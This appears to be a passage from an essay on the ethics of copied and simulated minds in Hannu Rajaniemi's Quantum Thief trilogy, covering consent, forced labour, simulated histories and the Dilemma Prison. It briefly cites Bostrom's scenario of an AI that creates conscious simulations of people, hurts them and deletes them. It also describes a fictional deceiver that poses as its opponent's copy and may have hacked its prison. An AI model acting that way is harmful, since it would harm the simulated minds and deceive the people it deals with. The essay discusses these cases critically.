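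A human mind is a safer component because its limits are familiar. The fan essay describes the Sobornost stripping gogols down, altering them and mixing them together until they suit a task. One example is the warmind that keeps shooting le Flambeur in the first chapter of *The Quantum Thief*, printed in Reactor's *The Quantum Thief (Excerpt)* (2011). It has hundreds of human eyes on stalks, and le Flambeur cannot fool it with optical illusions because its designers rearranged the visual parts of its brain. Some guns fire gogols, which try to hack into whatever they hit.

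The fan essay compares this economy to Robin Hanson's *If Uploads Come First*. Hanson, an economist, argued in 1994 that if people learned to copy minds before they could build artificial ones, copies would become so cheap that wages would fall towards the cost of running a copy. His uploads are poor but can be free workers competing for jobs, whereas the Sobornost owns its workers and doesn't pay them.

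The danger from dragons is a good reason not to build them, but the Sobornost could avoid them without enslaving people. In *The Causal Angel*, le Flambeur searches the whole Solar System's public data with a swarm of programs descended from the minds of rats and nematode worms. Such programs have their limits, and some work may need human judgement, but the Sobornost could ask for volunteers to do it. It hasn't given up dragons either, and the fan essay counts at least three occasions when somebody lets them loose.

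### From liberators to owners

Before the Collapse, Sumanguru, Chen and other future Founders fought on Earth in the Fedorovist movement to free enslaved uploads. Sumanguru, later the most feared of the Founders, had escaped from a black-box upload camp at the age of eleven. He grew up to lead the Fedorovists in Central Africa, where he wiped out the gogol trade. According to the fan essay, the world economy already depended on gogols, and le Flambeur brought about the Collapse by trying to break that economy for Pellegrini.

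Rajaniemi never explains step by step how the liberators became slaveholders, but the novels suggest some reasons. A freed gogol still needs a computer to run on, and, as Gwern observes, a mind in the Sobornost belongs forever to whoever runs it. The liberators closed the camps without giving the gogols control of their own hardware, and so became their new masters. Their project was also so large that they could always find a reason to keep the workforce. It was meant to bring back everyone who had ever died, so freeing the workers early would look like abandoning the dead.

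Sumanguru's Founder code suggests a more personal explanation. According to Gwern, the code contains blood, fire, electricity, screaming children and the wish for enemies to destroy. Those may well be memories of the camp. A sumanguru must preserve that rage to prove who he is, but he need not remember whom he was fighting for. In a passage the fan essay quotes, Pellegrini regards Sumanguru's copies as weapons "just asking for targets to be pointed at".

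The movement's language remained in use after its purpose was lost. Sebastian tries to collect a stolen mind, and when the Oubliette's vigilantes catch him, he destroys himself while spouting Fedorovist propaganda.

### Mieli's bargain

Near the end of *The Quantum Thief*, Mieli lets Pellegrini make gogols of her in exchange for permission to rescue le Flambeur and the Oubliette from destruction. Her consent to copying is probably as informed as any in the trilogy, since nobody deceives her about the terms and, after the Dilemma Prison, she knows how disorienting copying can be.

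It is more doubtful that she gives it freely. Her bargain resembles a rescue contract signed under the influence of danger, which a court can cancel under the 1989 salvage convention if the terms are unfair. An unlimited right to copy a person is a lot to demand in return for permission to save a city.

Pellegrini has also been influencing Mieli for a long time. In the chapter that Reactor prints, Mieli could have used Sobornost software to remove her distress after the Dilemma Prison, but chose not to because an Oortian warrior wouldn't. By soothing her anyway, Pellegrini overrode that decision. Mieli entered Pellegrini's service hoping to get back her lost lover, Sydän, and *The Causal Angel* implies that Pellegrini created Sydän to recruit her. If so, Pellegrini is asking for consent from someone whose mind she has edited and whose deepest wish she created.

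Even with a better history, it is unclear whether Mieli could consent on behalf of her copies. Each copy will remember agreeing, and if a copy is the same person as the original, each did agree. But people are entitled to change their minds, and a copy that has served Pellegrini for fifty years may have reasons to do so that Mieli lacked. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that nobody can validly sell themselves into slavery, because the sale gives up the freedom that would justify it. Mieli's copies are worse off than Mill's slave because they don't exist until after the agreement is made.

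### The Quiet

The Oubliette's citizens detest gogol slavery, but they must all serve terms as the Quiet. The city's computer assigns each mind to a machine while the Resurrection Men store the body. Some of the Quiet carry the city on its legs, and others defend it against the phoboi, self-replicating machines that infest Mars. Deveraux was living his third life in human form when he died, so he had presumably served twice.

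This resembles conscription more than slavery. Everybody serves, the term ends, and the city would not survive without the work. But it is not consensual, because children are born into the system. Its effects can also outlast the term. Deveraux's assistant, Siv Lindström, spent almost a century as a Quiet. She tells Isidore that after a while the machine's work came to seem like the way things should be, and that she still felt wrong when she was human again. Isidore suggests that such people sometimes want to be machines again, and that pirates can offer them that.

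Élodie objects that her generation did not make the phoboi and should not have to suffer for them. Her complaint is reasonable, though Fedorov, who thought everyone is born in debt to their ancestors, would have had little sympathy for it. The Oubliette would probably punish her for stealing a worker's mind by sending her into the Quiet early, where her own mind would be put to work.

The citizens do not know what they are serving, either. They believe their forebears were enslaved minds who rebelled and founded a free city. According to the fan essay, this history was fabricated to keep them calm. The hidden rulers who maintain it can alter people's memories as they enter and leave the Quiet. These rulers can't justify the Quiet as national service, as an honest city might, because they have falsified the facts citizens would need to judge it.

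### "At least they are alive"

The Sobornost has a serious defence, which is that everyone it leaves alone will eventually die, and death is worse than being deceived or made to work. A firefighter who drags an unwilling man out of a burning house also saves his life against his wishes. The plot of *The Causal Angel* supports this argument somewhat, because a black hole consumes Mars, and a mind that pirates had stolen from the Oubliette years earlier would have been safe elsewhere.

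The defence assumes that a copy is the person, but it has problems even if that is true. Deveraux was in no immediate danger until his daughter Élodie put fibres into his skull. She insists that "no one lost anything" because the city will bring him back, and the Sobornost makes the same argument with itself in the place of the Resurrection Men. Isidore answers her by sharing his memory of the failed resurrection, and she is so horrified that she turns the fibres on herself. Chen himself set the dragons on Earth, so he can claim little credit for rescuing anyone from them.

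A competent adult may also refuse treatment that would save her life. The Sobornost could reply that people who have never been gogols don't know what they are refusing. That would be an argument for waking the gogol, explaining what happened, and offering to switch it off. But the Sobornost builds obedience into its gogols, so their answers wouldn't reliably show what they wanted.

Above all, saving a life does not give the rescuer a right to the survivor's labour. By the Sobornost's own premise, a person survives only in a faithful copy, and a copy of Deveraux stripped down to his sense of taste is no longer faithful. The Sobornost could keep a complete copy of him in an archive and put only edited copies to work, but then the archived copy would be the one that saves him, and it would do so even if the Sobornost had never made the others.

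## Mind crime in simulated history and the Dilemma Prison

Unlike Marc Deveraux, who had a body and a life before pirates took his mind, many of the Sobornost's other victims came into existence inside its computers. In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the dangers of machines much smarter than people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the wrong done to such minds "mind crime." He imagined an AI that builds detailed simulations of people to study human psychology. If the simulations are conscious, the AI might create trillions of them, put them through whatever the research requires, and delete them once they are no longer useful.

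Eliezer Yudkowsky described the problem in his 2008 essay *Nonperson Predicates*. An AI can predict people's behavior better with more lifelike models of them, but a sufficiently lifelike model may itself be a person. Yudkowsky wanted a test to apply to a program before running it. The test could wrongly flag a harmless program, but it must never clear one that is a person. Nobody knows how to write such a test for detailed models of human beings. A simulated person can be in pain even if she isn't a copy of anyone who has lived.

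The Dilemma Prison and the simulated histories of the hsien-kus are two clear cases of mind crime. Rajaniemi had already written about both when Bostrom's book came out, in the same month as *The Causal Angel*, so he is unlikely to have taken anything from it. The phrase "mind crime" does not occur in the opening chapters of the first and last novels.

### How the hsien-kus rewrite the past

TV Tropes, a fan wiki, describes the hsien-kus, the Sobornost's historians, as eccentric scholars whom others regard as the silly aunts of the family.

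They have little to work with because the Collapse destroyed most of the evidence. The fan essay *Hannu Rajaniemi's "Quantum Thief" Trilogy* says they buy minds from Sirr and occasionally acquire artefacts. When a new fact contradicts their simulation of Earth's past, they wipe it, inhabitants included, and rerun history with the fact included. The essay calls this repeated genocide. It quotes le Flambeur, who wonders what the inhabitants make of their lives. "Only those who really existed have the right to live," he says, calling the rest "poor bastards".

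Suppose, for illustration, that the hsien-kus want to restore a city of one million people and need 100 simulation runs to get it right. They keep the last run and erase the other 99, so they restore one million people and discard 99 million. If an epidemic killed 10,000 of the real inhabitants, about a million simulated people die of it over the 100 runs, including 10,000 in the version the hsien-kus keep.

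Some people have proposed doing this in reality. *You only live twice* (Turchin, 2019), a talk that draws on Fedorov, suggests that a future superintelligent AI could simulate all of human history from DNA, records, archaeological finds and memories, then move everyone in the simulation to an afterlife that matches what they expected. Turchin recognises needless suffering and lack of consent as ethical problems. *Very accurate ancestor simulation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the project is feasible and that people could carry it out ethically.

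Any such project has to consider whether its draft simulations contain people. Suppose run 99 puts a baker's shop on the wrong side of the street, and run 100 corrects this. If the baker in run 100 is a person, it is because of what goes on in his mind, such as worrying about flour prices and missing his brother. The same things go on in the mind of the baker in run 99. The shop's real location makes run 100 more accurate, but it cannot make one baker conscious and the other not. So if the hsien-kus have brought people back in the final run, the late drafts contained people too.

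### Can the Sobornost justify the deletions?

If the hsien-kus accept that the drafts are people, they can't justify killing a draft baker by saying he is the wrong person. That only explains why he doesn't count as a success. A baby born yesterday isn't one of the historical dead either, and that wouldn't justify killing the baby. The Task is also supposed to end death for everyone, and each erased draft is another person who has died. In the example, the hsien-kus create 99 new dead for every person they restore.

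A subtler defence uses the Sobornost's belief that a person survives in any faithful copy, so the baker of run 99 may live on in the nearly identical baker of run 100. But if those two are close enough, the baker of run 99 was probably close enough to the historical baker too, and the hsien-kus had no need to replace him. The defence also doesn't cover people born after the corrected event. Parfit pointed out that a small change in when a couple conceive produces a different child, so correcting one fact in 1850 could fill a city with different people by 1900, and most people in the erased version would have no counterpart in the new one.

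Pausing simulated people is better than erasing them. The fan essay says that stopping a simulated person need not be so bad, and suggests storing the drafts or running them on reversible hardware that never loses data. A stored mind loses very little if somebody later wakes it, but if nobody ever does, it might as well be dead. The hsien-kus could go further and give every draft the kind of afterlife Turchin has in mind. In the example, this would take room for another 99 million people, which is trivial for a civilisation that runs trillions. Doing it for everyone who has ever lived would take about ten trillion places, which might strain even the Sobornost. Such an afterlife would solve the problem of deletion, but the drafts would still have gone through the epidemic.

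The Sobornost might promise to restore the deleted later, and it could keep this promise more easily than its promise to the historical dead. If the simulation is an ordinary deterministic program, anyone who has its starting conditions can rerun it and get exactly the same people. But someone must keep those conditions and intend to use them, and rerunning the program would repeat everything the people suffered the first time. Some believers in Tipler's theory would say that everyone comes back at the end of time whatever the hsien-kus do. The fan essay grants that this makes the difference between pausing and erasing arguably academic, but calls it "a sickeningly slippery slope". This reasoning would excuse any murder, and it would leave Chen with nothing to fight, since the dead he wants to rescue would come back anyway.

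The drafts may still be too coarse to contain anyone, but their lack of quantum detail does not show this, since gogols lack it too and the Sobornost counts them as people. The hsien-kus might avoid simulating people in the drafts by modelling crowds statistically, as epidemiologists do, and adding individual minds only in the last run. I doubt this would spare everyone, because much historical evidence depends on what particular people thought. To check a draft against a surviving letter, the hsien-kus have to simulate whoever wrote it. They could probably still create far fewer victims, but the novels give no sign that they try.

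Le Flambeur is careless about mind crime himself. In Rajaniemi's *The Causal Angel*, soon after refusing to wind back the mind of the four-year-old Matjek, he wants a pleasant place to make a call. He loads a piece of the hsien-kus' simulation, a basement bar in Paris full of "calm, friendly expatriate bustle". He orders a cocktail and never asks whether the expatriates are more than scenery.

### The moral status of digital minds

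Philosophers disagree about whether any program could be a victim. Some, like Chalmers, think consciousness depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of, so they would accept that a good enough simulation of a person could be a victim. The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism*, thinks that consciousness probably depends on being alive. On his view, even a detailed simulation of a brain might feel nothing, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. Eric Schwitzgebel (2025), in *AI and Consciousness*, expects people to build systems that are conscious according to some respectable theories but not others, without knowing which theories are right. Jeff Sebo (2025) argues in *The Moral Circle* that a being deserves some moral consideration if there is a realistic chance that it matters.

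These writers are mostly concerned with artificial intelligence. A simulated human is in one way an easier case, because its mind works like a human's and its cries of pain have the same internal causes, but Seth's objection still applies.

Uncertainty about whether the simulated people are conscious does not change the ratio of people the hsien-kus discard to people they restore. Let *p* be the probability that a simulation as detailed as theirs contains conscious people. In the example, they restore an expected *p* × 1 million people and discard an expected *p* × 99 million, so the ratio is 99 to one for any *p* above zero. It would change only if the drafts and the final run differed in detail. If Seth is right and *p* is close to zero, the hsien-kus have probably killed nobody in their simulations, but then the Great Common Task is hopeless and the Founders are probably not conscious.

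### The game in the Dilemma Prison

The copies in the Dilemma Prison are clearly conscious within the story, because one of them narrates it. In the opening chapter of *The Quantum Thief*, le Flambeur is naked in a glass cell with a gun, and has a neighbour on each of four sides. He plays against them one at a time, and each player either shoots or holds fire. Sometimes the wardens, called Archons, change the setting to a trench war or to two cars driving at each other.

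Rajaniemi gives no point values, but the ones that the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in his tournaments of the game fit the description:

| | Neighbour holds fire | Neighbour shoots |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner holds fire** | 3 points each | Prisoner 0, neighbour 5 |
| **Prisoner shoots** | Prisoner 5, neighbour 0 | 1 point each |

If a prisoner has outscored his neighbours at the end of a round, copies of him permanently replace them. The fan-written *Wiki/Glossary for The Quantum Thief / The Fractal Prince / Jean le Flambeur* compares this to Conway's Game of Life, a grid on which each cell lives or dies according to its neighbours.

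Cooperation can spread because prisoners play each neighbour repeatedly. Suppose a prisoner who always shoots has four neighbours who play tit-for-tat, holding fire in the first game and then copying the other player's last move. If a round has ten games against each neighbour, the shooter gets 5 points from the first game and 1 from each of the other nine, for 14 per neighbour and 56 in all. Each tit-for-tat player gets only 9 points against him. But if that player's other three neighbours also play tit-for-tat, he gets 30 from each of them and finishes with 99, so a copy of him takes over the shooter's cell. If a round had only one game per neighbour, the shooter would win by 20 points to 9.

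The Archons also alter a prisoner's brain slightly each time he dies, to create new variants to select from. They claim this will eventually turn any prisoner into a cooperator. But the scoring rewards prudence as much as kindness. The warmind in the next cell plays tit-for-tat and has shot le Flambeur fourteen thousand times. Le Flambeur tries to look as if he is about to lower his gun, so that the warmind will hold fire while he shoots.

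The Archons make sure he feels each bullet, because they consider the pain educational. He later says he was shooting himself in the head "every hour or so". If three million copies of him each die once an hour, there are 72 million deaths a day. These copies closely match Bostrom's description, because the Archons make them for a purpose, hurt them in the process, and delete the ones that don't serve it.

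### The All-Defector

The prisoners tell each other about the All-Defector, which is never punished for shooting. When le Flambeur meets it, he sees a copy of himself lounging by a swimming pool with a book he likes, and he does not shoot.

He has a reason to. Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1983 that two players who know they reason identically should cooperate, because each can be sure the other will make the same choice. They can then only score 3 points each by cooperating or 1 point each by defecting. The All-Defector exploits this argument by looking like a copy of its opponent while reasoning differently. Its disguise also protects it from the retaliation that ruins an ordinary shooter. If it could fool all four neighbours in all ten games of a round, it would score 200 points.

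According to TV Tropes, the All-Defector wins by simulating its opponents well enough to predict them. The fan essay argues that a prisoner could not have the computing power to do this in the instant before an opponent recognises it, and suggests that it had probably got into the system running the Prison. Either way, if its models of its opponents are as good as the story requires, it commits a mind crime every time it plays.

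Le Flambeur also beats the All-Defector this way at the end of *The Causal Angel*. By then it has taken over Chen's guberniya, with all its computing power. Le Flambeur gets it to simulate him in increasing detail, memory by memory, until some of the simulated thieves are enough like him to break out. The All-Defector loses because it treats its models as tools for prediction, when they are people with plans of their own. The fan essay notes that Rajaniemi never fully explains the trick, so this account is partly reconstruction.

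### Did le Flambeur consent?

The last novel reveals that an earlier le Flambeur arranged his own imprisonment. According to Gwern, the Prison was the one place where he might become kind enough to use the Kaminari jewel. TV Tropes adds that he had his memory wiped first. The fan essay quotes the reasoning behind the plan: "Evolutionary algorithms are still one of the best ways to create new things."

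Le Flambeur was mostly risking other people's lives, because copies that have lived apart are different people. So he can't defend the risk by saying that people may take great risks with their own lives. Even if he regarded every copy as himself, he was accepting an appalling bargain. Mieli brings out one le Flambeur and leaves several million behind, so he should have expected to wake up as one of those who stay.

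Unlike Mieli's copies, who will remember agreeing to be copied, Jean le Flambeur's copies in the Prison don't remember agreeing. When Mieli's ship asks him why he was there, he has no idea. A volunteer in a medical trial can normally withdraw, but his copies don't know they volunteered, and the Archons would not release them even if they knew. Each alteration to their brains also makes them less like the man who agreed. And he could not consent for the other inmates, whom his copies shoot and, when they win, erase.

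The best evidence against the plan is the reaction of the thief who comes out of the Prison. According to TV Tropes, he is horrified to learn of the plan and turns on his former self. The earlier le Flambeur wanted to produce someone with better values than his own, so he can hardly dismiss that person's verdict. His successor would not exist without the Prison, but he can still be right to condemn it, just as many people are right to condemn events that led to their existence.

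Readers disagree about what happens to the copies left in the Prison. Gwern thinks the jewel opens a door for every le Flambeur, including those still inside. According to TV Tropes, the last scene shows the rescue of one more copy, and Rajaniemi leaves open whether the jewel or Pellegrini is responsible. Neither account mentions the copies that had already lost a round.
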